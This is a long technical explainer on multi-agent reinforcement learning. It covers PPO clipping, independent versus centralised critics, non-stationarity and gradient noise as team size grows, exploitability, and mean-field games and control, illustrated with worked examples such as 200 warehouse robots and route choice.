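# Training stability in large multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the use of population statistics to guide learning

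## What are many-agent learning systems, and what counts as stable training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this to several learning programs, or agents, that act in one environment. Its applications include traffic control, robot swarms and energy markets, some of which involve hundreds or thousands of agents. Practitioners expect training at that scale to be noisy, because each agent's reward depends on what all the others do, and the others are learning too. Some methods still produce steady results. Many of them use a simplification from statistical physics. If the agents are interchangeable, the learner can work with the distribution of the whole population without tracking what each agent does. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*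 (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) develops the mathematics of this approach.

### Learning with one agent

The standard model of the single-agent problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then gives the agent a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards, usually with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ onwards under the policy $\pi$.

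Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes an agent that walks along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent earns a reward of 1 for entering the rightmost cell and no other reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent always walks right, the value of the middle cell satisfies $V = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V$ is about 0.976. The left cell, one step further from the reward, has a value of about 0.857. A learning agent does not know these probabilities and has to estimate the values from experience.

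Many current methods represent the policy as a neural network with parameters $\theta$ and improve it by following a policy gradient. In the simplest version the agent plays an episode, and the algorithm then makes each action more likely in proportion to the return $G$ that followed it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^t\, G\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The trouble is that $G$ depends on luck as well as on the action, so the updates are noisy. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract a baseline from $G$, typically an estimate of $V(s)$. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged and can reduce its variance a good deal. What remains after the subtraction is an estimate of the advantage $A$: how much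 better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Methods that learn both parts go by the name actor-critic, the actor being the policy and the critic the value estimate.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of experience, and noted that doing this with the plain gradient often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their method tracks the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(a \mid s) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$ between the new and old probabilities of an action, and maximises the average of

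$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action did better than expected, the objective rises as the action's probability rises, but only up to 1.2 times the old probability. If the action did worse, the objective rises as the action's probability falls, but only down to 0.8 times the old probability. Changes that make the objective worse still count in full. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a way to approximate a trust region with little computation. A trust region is a hard limit on the distance between successive policies.

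Clipping had a large effect in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues ran each variant three times on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. It was −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty, because on one task the trained policy ended up far worse than random.

### From one agent to N

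With $N$ agents, the next state depends on the joint action $(a^1, \dots, a^N)$, and agent $i$ receives a reward $r^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$. When all the $r^i$ are the same function, the agents have a shared or team reward and the task is cooperative. When agents have individual rewards, their interests may agree, conflict, or partly agree and partly conflict. Usually no agent observes the full state. Each agent receives a local observation, such as the image from a robot's own camera, and must act on that or on its history of observations.

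One central controller could in principle choose every agent's action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two hundred robots with five moves each have $5^{200}$ joint actions, roughly $10^{140}$. A common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's observations, but the finished policies use only local information. Parameter sharing is also common. All agents run the same network, which is trained on experience from all of them. They can still behave differently because their observations differ, and a designer can also add an identity label to the input. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, added such a label for the video game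 Pong so that one network could play both paddles.

PPO is used in this setting in two main forms. In independent PPO (IPPO), the critic estimates value from an agent's local observation, while in multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) it also receives global information. In both, the actor uses only local observations and the critic is needed only during training, so either system can run without a central controller.

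Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested IPPO on a benchmark where a team of game units fights units controlled by the game's built-in AI. Without clipping, IPPO performed poorly on all six maps in that comparison. Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version did not restore performance, which rules out the explanation that clipping helps only by slowing learning down. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggested that clipping suppresses updates that would be catastrophic while the other agents are changing, but this remains a hypothesis because the experiment did not measure that mechanism.

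The benefit of the central critic is less clear. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that giving the critic the full state made results substantially worse on several hard maps. A few months later Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that MAPPO and IPPO performed about equally well on most maps of the same benchmark. The gap was wider on the map with the largest team, 27 units, where their best MAPPO variant won 93.8% of games and IPPO won 69.5%. The choice of critic input probably explains part of the disagreement, because that variant combined global and agent-specific information and left out redundant information. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) also reports that the two typically perform similarly, and that a critic with hand-picked, task-relevant inputs can do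 better than either. In November 2026 Garrido-Merchán still listed decentralised actors with a centralised critic as a heuristic with no convergence guarantee.

### Two hundred robots

Suppose 200 identical robots move around a warehouse floor. In a gathering task, their shared reward is minus their average distance to the centre of the group. In an alignment task, each robot's heading is an arrow of length 1, and the shared reward is the length of the average arrow. This length is 1 if all the robots face the same way and near 0 if their headings are spread evenly in all directions.

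In both tasks it makes no difference which robot is where. Swap robot 17 with robot 140 and the reward is the same, and so are the odds of everything that happens next. Agents with this property are exchangeable. Each agent's reward and movement then depend on the others only through the empirical distribution, the fraction of the population in each state:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \delta_{s^j},$$

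where $\delta_{s^j}$ puts a weight of one on the state of agent $j$. If the floor has ten zones, a list of which zone each robot is in can take $10^{200}$ values. The empirical distribution can take about $1.8 \times 10^{15}$, and it fits into ten numbers however many robots there are. The fractions jump about as individual robots move, though less and less as the population grows, and in the limit of an infinite population this sampling noise disappears.

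Exchangeability is an assumption about the task and can easily fail. If thirty of the robots carry heavy loads and turn slowly, or if each robot must stay close to one particular partner, the ten fractions leave out relevant information.

### Two targets: team optimum and Nash equilibrium

A single agent has one obvious target, the policy with the highest return, but a group of agents has at least two. One is the team optimum, the set of policies, one per agent, that gives the group the highest total return. Another is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can increase its own return by changing only its own policy.

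Exploitability measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. It is the most that any one agent could gain by switching alone:

$$\max_i\ \max_{\pi_i'}\ \big[\,J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi)\,\big],$$

where $J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Usage varies a little. Garrido-Merchán keeps the word for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and uses "NashConv" for the sum of the possible gains over all agents.

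An equilibrium can have a much lower total payoff than the team optimum. In the prisoner's dilemma with Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, two agents that cooperate get 3 each, two that defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Mutual cooperation is the team optimum, with a total of 6, but its exploitability is 2. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and its total is 2.

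The conflict is milder when all agents share the same reward. The team optimum is then always an equilibrium, since no agent can improve on the best return the group can get. But there may be other, much worse equilibria, and the group can settle in one of them.

### What "stable" can mean

Claims about stability usually rest on a training curve, which plots the average reward per episode against training time. Lee and colleagues, for instance, trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds and plotted the mean with a shaded band for its 95% confidence interval. People use "stable" for several properties, and a smooth curve with a narrow band is evidence for only some of them.

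The band measures the spread between runs. A small spread means that the result is repeatable, but a repeatable result can still be poor. On one hard StarCraft map, Yu and colleagues recorded a median win rate of 9.4% for QMix, a competing method, with a standard deviation of only 2.0 over six seeds. IPPO had a median of 84.4% and a standard deviation of 33.3. Five runs near 84% and one at zero would produce about that much spread. IPPO's results vary more on this map, but almost anyone would still prefer it for its much higher median win rate.

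Stability can also mean that performance does not collapse late in training. A learning curve can reveal a collapse, but a summary score may not. Yu and colleagues scored each run by the median of its last ten evaluations, which one or two disastrous results would barely change. The ranking of algorithms can also depend on the period over which reward is averaged. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO came first on 30 games by average reward over all of training, but on 19 by average reward over the last 100 episodes, while ACER, one of the other two, came first on 28 by that second measure.

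Low gradient variance is a property of the updates and is not visible on the learning curve. Researchers can measure the variance by holding the policy fixed, estimating the gradient from many separate batches and calculating how much the estimates differ. A very small step size can produce a smooth curve from extremely noisy gradients, but it also slows learning.

Another kind of stability is convergence of the policies themselves, which a flat return curve can wrongly suggest. Garrido-Merchán simulates an idealised learning process, with vanishingly small steps, in rock-paper-scissors. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and circles around the equilibrium of one third each without ever approaching it. Since the game is symmetric and one side's win is the other's loss, the average return in self-play is always zero, so its plot is flat even though the policy keeps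 changing.

That policy can also be exploited. An opponent that always plays paper wins 40% of games against the starting probabilities and loses 25%, an average gain of 0.15 per game. If two programs always play rock, they draw every game, so their curve is flat with no spread, but their exploitability is 1, the highest the game allows.

Measuring exploitability takes an extra experiment. Researchers freeze every agent's policy except one, train a new agent in place of the remaining one, and record how much more reward it gets than the agent it replaced. For the 200 robots that share a policy, retraining one is enough because they are exchangeable. The measured gain is only a lower bound on exploitability because the new agent may not find the best response.

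Even low exploitability does not rule out a bad policy. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go after the stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 regardless, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Garrido-Merchán calculates that a pair of learners who make rare random mistakes spends 99.995% of its time hunting hare. The training curve would stay almost flat at 3, and neither hunter could gain by switching alone. The robots could get stuck in the same way at the worse of two charging points if the better one only works when most of the group is there. Detecting this requires an outside reference, such as the return a central planner would get on the same problem.

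In cooperative tasks, the team's return is the objective, so a rise in win rate from 9% to 84% is a real improvement. Garrido-Merchán therefore goes too far in concluding that a curve of self-play return is uninformative in every setting except a shared reward with central control. The criticism does hold for agents that will later have to work with partners from outside their own training run, because agents that train together can develop private conventions. Pairing agents from separate runs, a test known as cross-play, exposes these conventions, which the original training curve does not show.

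## Why does training get noisier as agents are added?

Each of the 200 warehouse robots learns from rewards that also depend on the other 199, which causes two separate problems. The first is non-stationarity. The other robots are learning too, so the same behaviour can earn a different average reward later in training. The second is cross-agent noise. The other robots choose their actions partly at random, so any single reward reflects those random choices as well as the robot's own action. Freezing the other robots' policies would end the non-stationarity but not the noise, because a frozen policy still picks actions partly at random.

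### Other agents keep changing

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, define non-stationarity through an agent's expected return. Suppose agent $i$ keeps its policy $\pi_i$ while the others move from $\pi_{-i}$ to $\pi'_{-i}$. Then in general

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \neq J_i(\pi_i, \pi'_{-i}).$$

A robot that always takes the left aisle does well while most other robots use the right one, but does badly once they learn to go left. Proofs that single-agent methods converge assume fixed transition probabilities and rewards, so they do not apply when the other robots are also learning.

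Non-stationarity also makes old data less useful. Many methods store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, but as Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, those steps come from a time when the other agents behaved differently. To address this, they gave each agent's critic the actions of all agents as input. Given the current state and everyone's actions, the probability of each next state stays the same even when policies change. The critic's target still changes, though, because it includes future rewards, which depend on how the other agents will act.

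Lowe and colleagues tried this on a task in which a speaker sees the colour of a target landmark and a listener has to go to it. After 25,000 training episodes, the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time with their critic and 32.0% of the time with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm they built on. They suspect that the older methods failed because the feedback was inconsistent, since a speaker that sends the right signal still gets a poor reward if the listener goes the wrong way. That would happen even if the listener had stopped learning, so it is an example of cross-agent noise with only two agents.

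### One agent's share of a common reward

A small example shows how this noise grows. Suppose $N$ agents each choose $+1$ or $-1$ independently and with equal probability, and all of them receive the average choice as their reward:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a^j.$$

If agent $i$ switches from $-1$ to $+1$, $R$ rises by $2/N$. The choices of the other $N-1$ agents add a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N-1}/N$, which is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

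$$\frac{2/N}{1/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

This is 0.2 with 100 agents and 0.02 with 10,000.

To find out that $+1$ is better, the agent can try each action $m$ times and compare the average rewards. The true difference is $2/N$, and the standard deviation of the measured difference is about $\sqrt{2/(mN)}$. The true difference is twice this standard deviation when $m = 2N$, so the number of trials needed grows in proportion to $N$, from 200 per action with 100 agents to 20,000 per action with 10,000 agents.

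Rescaling the reward does not help. If the agents receive the sum of the choices instead of the average, the signal is 2 and the noise is about $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same. But the variance of the reward rises with $N$ for the sum and falls with $N$ for the average, so variance alone is a poor guide to how hard the learning problem is.

A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this growth in general. In 2005 Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a minimum for any learner that receives only the shared reward. In their problem each of $n$ agents has two actions, a right one worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0, and the learner receives the average. That average can take only $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different records of rewards. A deterministic learner can therefore end up with at most $(n+1)^m$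 different policies, but there are $2^n$ possible combinations of right actions. With too few trials, some combinations are out of its reach. Bagnell and Ng show that getting within 0.05 of the best score can take at least

$$\frac{0.32\,n - 1.39}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights this comes to about 2,800, or more than seven years at one trial a day. If the learner also receives each agent's own reward, and each agent directly affects only a few neighbours, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$.

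### Noise in the policy gradient

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how much of this noise gets into an agent's updates. They compared two estimates of the same gradient. One weights agent $i$'s action by the value of the whole joint action, and the other weights it by a value that averages over what the other agents might have done. Both are right on average, but the joint-action estimate has extra variance of at most

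$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Here $B_i$ is the maximum length of the vector $\nabla \log \pi_i$. $\epsilon$ is the largest local advantage of any agent, meaning the most that one agent's choice of action can shift the expected return from its average when the other agents' actions are fixed.

This is an upper limit, and its growth with $n$ depends on $\epsilon$. In the example with the average reward, $\epsilon$ is $1/N$, so the limit is about $B_i^2/N$ and shrinks as agents join. With the sum, $\epsilon$ is 1 and the limit is about $N B_i^2$. Linear growth therefore assumes that one agent's effect on the reward stays the same size as the team grows. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured a variance of 8.9 with 5 agents and about 5,700 with 1,500 agents in a congestion game with a shared cost. *Structured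 Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower limit for a related comparison, which shows that the extra variance cannot be zero under certain conditions.

Kuba and colleagues also analysed a counterfactual baseline. It holds the other agents' actions fixed, averages the value over agent $i$'s possible actions, and subtracts that average. In the example, this removes exactly what the others contributed. The limit on the extra variance becomes $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, with no factor of $n$. But the proof assumes that the critic's values are exact. If the shared reward is the only source of information, the critic has to learn every agent's contribution from it, so Bagnell and Ng's minimum applies to the critic's training too.

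Even a perfect counterfactual baseline leaves the noise from the agent's own exploration. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline with the lowest possible variance and added a practical version to MAPPO. On one StarCraft map, the standard deviation of the gradient norm fell by two thirds, from 0.067 to 0.022. With six agents controlling the joints of a simulated robot, it fell only from 0.337 to 0.306.

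Gradient variance can also be low when a team is barely learning, as an example from Lowe and colleagues shows. $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team gets a reward of 1 only if all of them choose 1. (Their proposition also rewards the case where all choose 0, but their proof does not, and with that extra reward the true gradient at the starting point would be zero.) A single trial produces a useful gradient only when every agent chooses 1, which has probability $0.5^N$. Each added agent halves this probability, so it is 1 in 1,024 with ten agents and about 1 in a million with twenty. The variance of the gradient is proportional to $0.5^N - 0.5^{2N}$, so it falls too. But the average gradient falls faster than the standard deviation, so the ratio of signal to noise shrinks roughly as $2^{-N/2}$. In every failed trial the reward and the update are both zero, so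 the team's training curve would be flat and show little noise.

The benefit of a less noisy training signal seems to depend on team size. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared the shared reward with less noisy signals in teams of language models. One of these signals estimates how much the team would lose without a given agent. For one role, this estimate was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward in teams of three, but only 0.09 times as noisy in teams of nine. In teams of nine, agents trained on this estimate learned faster in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, a different low-noise signal made no difference, but the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as that signal.

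### Sparse and crowded grids

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for both problems in one set of experiments. Agents moved around a square grid towards a single goal, each earning 1 for reaching it and losing 0.005 per step. The grids were 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide, and the density ranged from one agent per 32 cells to one per two cells. Teams ranged from 2 to 288 agents. Yamaguchi trained agents on 19 combinations of size and density for up to 1,500 episodes each, with 50 random seeds. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return of each action, and shared one network whose input included identity labels.

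The study's two main measures were the success rate, which is the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal, and a stability index based on the variance of the temporal-difference error. This error is the gap between the network's estimate of a return and a revised estimate one step later. Yamaguchi treats its variance as a sign of drift, meaning changes in the odds an agent faces caused by the other agents' learning. The study measured gradient noise separately, using the variance of the gradient's length.

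Agents coordinated reliably only on small, sparse grids. Learning was fragile in a region between reliable coordination and outright failure, and Yamaguchi calls each boundary of this region an instability ridge. Training converged smoothly with 16 agents on the 16-by-16 grid. With 18 agents on the 24-by-24 grid, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered, even though the density was half as high, so the number of agents alone does not determine stability. With 36 agents on the larger grid, the temporal-difference variance kept growing throughout training, which Yamaguchi attributes to drift. With 144 or more agents, drift weakened, but gradient noise grew sharply late in training and the agents ended up jammed.

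Separating drift from gradient noise is useful, but this evidence for a switch between them is weak. In the main text, the temporal-difference variance rises with both density and grid size, but in the appendix it depends mainly on grid size and is smaller on large grids. Gradient noise in this study also differs from cross-agent noise, because Yamaguchi measured it while the policies were changing. The success rate is also hard to interpret, because training episodes ended once the total reward reached $0.8N$. If test episodes followed the same rule, those with large teams would often have ended before the last agents arrived.

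When Yamaguchi also removed the identity labels, the temporal-difference variance stayed low and success no longer varied with density. However, the agents did not coordinate at any density, and the gradients were often several times larger. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the drift. This conclusion follows only if drift means differences between the agents' environments. Agents without labels still share a policy that changes during training, so each still faces non-stationarity in the sense of Lin and colleagues.

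### Why independent learners often train well

Independent learners often do surprisingly well despite these problems. IPPO can match MAPPO on most StarCraft maps, and Lee and colleagues found that independent learners in a two-player version of Space Invaders did no worse with a team reward than with individual rewards. The Space Invaders result is easy to explain because two agents create little noise for each other, but the success of the larger StarCraft teams needs more explanation.

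When agents share a reward, their separate updates are compatible. Bagnell and Ng cite a result by Peshkin and colleagues that the policy gradient of a whole team splits into one piece per agent, which each agent can estimate from its own actions and the shared reward. If all agents take a small step at the same time, the team moves up its own gradient, so the simultaneous changes do no harm. Agents with conflicting interests have no such common gradient and can end up cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors.

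The steps must be small, and clipping helps keep them small. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) proves that an update improves an agent's return if the predicted gain exceeds a penalty proportional to $N\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is the total distance that all agents' policies have moved, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. If clipping kept every probability ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, each agent could move by at most 0.1, so the total could reach 0.5 with 5 agents and 20 with 200. Keeping the total within 0.5 with 200 agents would require a clipping range of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.2.

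Sun and colleagues found experimentally that the right clipping range depended strongly on the number of agents. IPPO and MAPPO performed about equally well, which suggests that the limit on updates matters more than the type of critic. But the bound describes a worst case and is probably much stricter than practice requires. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues got their good StarCraft results with a clipping range of 0.2.

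Clipping limits the damage from noisy updates, but parameter sharing can reduce the noise itself. Return to the example with the average reward, and suppose that all $N$ agents use one policy, which chooses $+1$ with probability $\theta = 0.5$. Each step now provides $N$ samples for the same parameter. If $S$ is the sum of the choices, the reward is $S/N$, the $N$ gradient terms $\nabla \log \pi$ add up to $2S$, and the estimate of the gradient is

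$$\frac{S}{N} \times 2S = \frac{2S^2}{N}.$$

For large $N$, the estimate for the shared parameters has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is therefore about 0.7 and does not shrink as agents are added, whereas for an agent with its own parameters it would be about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The estimate is also never negative, so no update moves the policy in the wrong direction. The reward is positive when most agents choose $+1$, which reinforces $+1$, and negative when most choose $-1$, which discourages $-1$.

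This works because every agent has the same thing to learn. In Bagnell and Ng's problem, each agent has its own correct action, so a single policy without identity labels could not represent the solution. With labels it could, but the network would again have to learn $n$ separate facts from one reward.

Adding agents can even make learning easier when each agent has its own reward. Suppose agent $i$'s reward is its own choice plus the average choice of the population. Its action changes its reward by slightly more than 2, while the other agents add noise of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 agents, the effect of the action is about 20 times the noise, and this ratio improves as more agents join because the others' random choices average out. The average can still drift as the agents learn, but small updates keep that drift slow.

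Recent comparisons of independent and centralised training are mixed. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, both IPPO (independent) and MAPPO (centralised) performed well in most scenarios, with IPPO ahead in three. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) reports that MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and kept higher returns in a board game with both cooperation and competition.

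Yang and Liu tested IPPO and MAPPO on a task where agents assign computing jobs to servers of differing efficiency. With two agents, both methods did about as well as Yang and Liu's own method, which adds guidance from an engineering model. With ten agents, their best scores were about −29, against −9.7 for the guided method, even though they had trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. MAPPO's central critic probably helped so little because it estimates the value of a state without information about which actions the other agents are about to take. Subtracting that estimate from the return does not remove the noise from those actions.

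## How can a whole population be replaced by one agent and a distribution?

A single warehouse robot is hard to predict, but the fraction of robots in each zone is much easier to predict. If each of 200 robots independently has a 20% chance of being in a certain zone, the fraction there has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. With 20,000 robots this falls to 0.28 points, and in the limit of an infinite population the fraction is exactly 20%. Each robot then faces a predictable crowd, even though the robots in it act partly at random. The mean-field approach solves the problem for the infinite population and then applies the solution to the real robots. This introduces an error that depends on the number of robots.

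### From gases to games

The idea comes from the physics of gases. In the 1950s the mathematician Mark Kac studied models in which particles collide at random. According to *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos*, the density of the particles in these models evolves deterministically as their number goes to infinity. In the 1960s Henry McKean extended the theory to particles that move under continuous random forces and respond to the distribution of all the others. McKean wanted a probabilistic way to represent solutions of physics equations such as Boltzmann's and Vlasov's, according to *McKean-Vlasov Differential Equations* (Pagliarani, 2026).

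Unlike gas particles, the players in a game make decisions. The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal studied games among large numbers of anonymous players in 1988, but the present theory dates from the mid-2000s, when two groups developed it independently. Huang, Malhamé and Caines, who came from control engineering, pointed out its close connection with the physics of large particle systems in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2006). The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions published "Mean field games" in 2007. Both versions, like the physics, find the solution by studying one typical individual and the distribution around it.

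### Why the distribution becomes predictable

Suppose the agents are exchangeable and all follow the same policy $\pi(a \mid s)$. An agent in state $s$ that takes action $a$ moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a, \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of the population in each state. Because the agents are exchangeable, $\mu$ can replace a list of every agent's state, but it is still random in a finite population.

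The law of large numbers removes this randomness when agents are independent. The robots are not independent, because each one responds to the distribution and so to all the others. The missing step is a property that Kac called propagation of chaos, in which "chaos" means statistical independence. *Random many-particle systems* gives Kac's definition, which in the notation used here requires that for any fixed number $k$ of agents,

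$$\Pr(s_t^1 = x_1, \dots, s_t^k = x_k) \;\to\; \prod_{j=1}^{k} \mu_t(x_j) \quad \text{as } N \to \infty.$$

The states of any few agents become independent draws from the same distribution $\mu_t$. The chaos "propagates" because agents that start out independent stay independent.

Pagliarani explains informally why a few particles in a very large population stay almost independent if they start independently and each has its own source of randomness. Almost all of the empirical distribution comes from the other particles, so these few hardly influence one another through it.

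When time moves in steps, the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that at time $t$ the actual fractions are close to $\mu_t$. Given where all the robots are now, each one picks its action and moves independently of the rest. The fraction that ends up in any zone therefore has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{N})$ around its expected value, or 3.5 percentage points for 200 robots. That expected value depends on the actual fractions, which were close to $\mu_t$. If $P$ changes only gradually with the distribution, the expected value must be close to what $\mu_t$ itself would give. So the fractions at time $t+1$ are again close to a predictable distribution, and the argument can start over for the next step. In the limit the randomness is gone:

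$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \mu_t(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t).$$

The sum adds up everyone who arrives in $s'$, from any state and by any action. A shorter way to write this is $\mu_{t+1} = T(\mu_t, \pi)$.

Carmona and Laurière use a network of computers as an example. Each computer is either defended or undefended, and either infected or susceptible, which makes four states. It can request a change of protection, and its risk of infection can depend on how many others are infected. A policy for the whole network consists of four probabilities, one for each state, that a computer in that state requests a change. $T$ maps these probabilities and the current fraction of computers in each state to the next four fractions. This calculation is the same however many computers there are.

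The example also includes random changes in the intensity of attacks, which affect every computer at once. This common noise does not average out, however large the population is, so the distribution remains random, but only because of the noise that all the agents share.

Carmona and Laurière compare the $N$-agent system with the infinite system under the same random draws. If an agent's next state depends continuously on its current state and on the distribution, then at any given time its state in the $N$-agent system converges to its state in the infinite one as $N$ grows. The empirical distribution also converges, and so does the average cost if the cost is continuous and bounded.

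The continuity condition matters in practice. *Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean Field Games* (Cui, 2024) gives the example of a majority vote in which everyone chooses between two options at random. Whatever the population size, the fractions are close to one half, but the winner is still random. A deterministic distribution cannot represent this, because a single vote can push the fraction past one half and change the outcome. A warehouse gate that opens only when more than half of the robots are waiting at it could cause the same problem.

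### Mean-field control: a planner for the whole population

In the cooperative case, which is called mean-field control, a planner chooses one policy for everyone in order to maximise the population's average reward. If $r(s, a, \mu)$ is the reward of one agent, this average is

$$\bar r(\mu, \pi) = \sum_s \mu(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s, a, \mu).$$

Both the average reward and the next distribution depend only on $\mu$ and $\pi$. The planner therefore faces a Markov decision process of its own, in which the state is the distribution and the action is a policy for the whole population. The best achievable return $V$ satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits it into the reward now and the discounted value of what comes next:

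$$V(\mu) = \max_\pi \big[\, \bar r(\mu, \pi) + \gamma\, V(T(\mu, \pi)) \,\big].$$

A solution has two levels. The upper-level policy maps the distribution to a lower-level policy $\pi$, which each agent uses to choose an action based on its own state. For example, a traffic authority could use an upper-level policy to pick a routing rule for the current congestion, and that rule would determine where each car turns.

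The planner's problem contains no other learners, so $T$ and $\bar r$ stay the same throughout training. This removes the non-stationarity of independent learning, and the standard single-agent theory applies again. Carmona and Laurière prove, under mild conditions, that each pass of the Bellman equation over an estimate of $V$ multiplies its largest error by at most $\gamma$, so repeated passes converge to $V$ from any reasonable starting estimate. Carmona and Laurière also show that some optimal upper-level policy is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice for the same distribution.

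The lower-level policy, by contrast, may have to be random. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a large population chooses once between two roads. The narrow road costs each driver $m$, the fraction of the population that uses it, and the wide road always costs 1. The average cost is

$$m \times m + (1 - m) \times 1,$$

which is lowest at $m = 1/2$, where it is 0.75. All drivers start in the same state, so a deterministic lower-level policy would send every one of them down the same road, at a cost of 1. To reach 0.75 with one shared policy, the planner has to tell everyone to toss a coin. An ordinary Markov decision process differs in this respect, since it always has a deterministic optimal policy under standard conditions.

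A planner with 200 real drivers could instead assign 100 specific drivers to each road. The average cost would then be exactly 0.75, compared with 0.75125 for coin tosses, which rarely split the drivers evenly. Cui cites work showing that, more generally, using the same policy for all agents in mean-field control loses only a negligible amount of performance.

The planner's state has to be the whole distribution. Ordinary Q-learning leaves the distribution out, because its table holds an estimated return only for each state and action of a single agent. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning*, tested ordinary Q-learning on a problem with two states. In either state an agent can stay or try to move, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 from state 0 and 0.8 from state 1. Part of the reward is a penalty of ten times the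 distance between the population's distribution and a fixed 60–40 split. If the population is ten percentage points away from that split, every agent loses 1, whatever its own state and action.

The table's values after 10,000 steps depended on where the population had started. The estimated return for staying in state 0 was −4.41 when 1% of the agents began there and −4.87 when 99% did. In state 1, staying had a higher estimated return than moving after the 1% start, but the two were equal after the 99% start. Some of the difference may come from unfinished learning, but longer training would not fix the basic fault, which is that the reward depends on the distribution and the table has no entry for it.

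Gu and colleagues solve this by assigning values to pairs of a distribution and a policy:

$$Q(\mu, \pi) = \bar r(\mu, \pi) + \gamma \max_{\pi'} Q(T(\mu, \pi), \pi').$$

They prove that the true values satisfy this equation and that, with bounded rewards, no other bounded function within the natural range does. If the agents do not affect one another, $Q(\mu, \pi)$ is the average of the ordinary single-agent values over the population. *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies* (2026) derives a continuous-time counterpart of this result.

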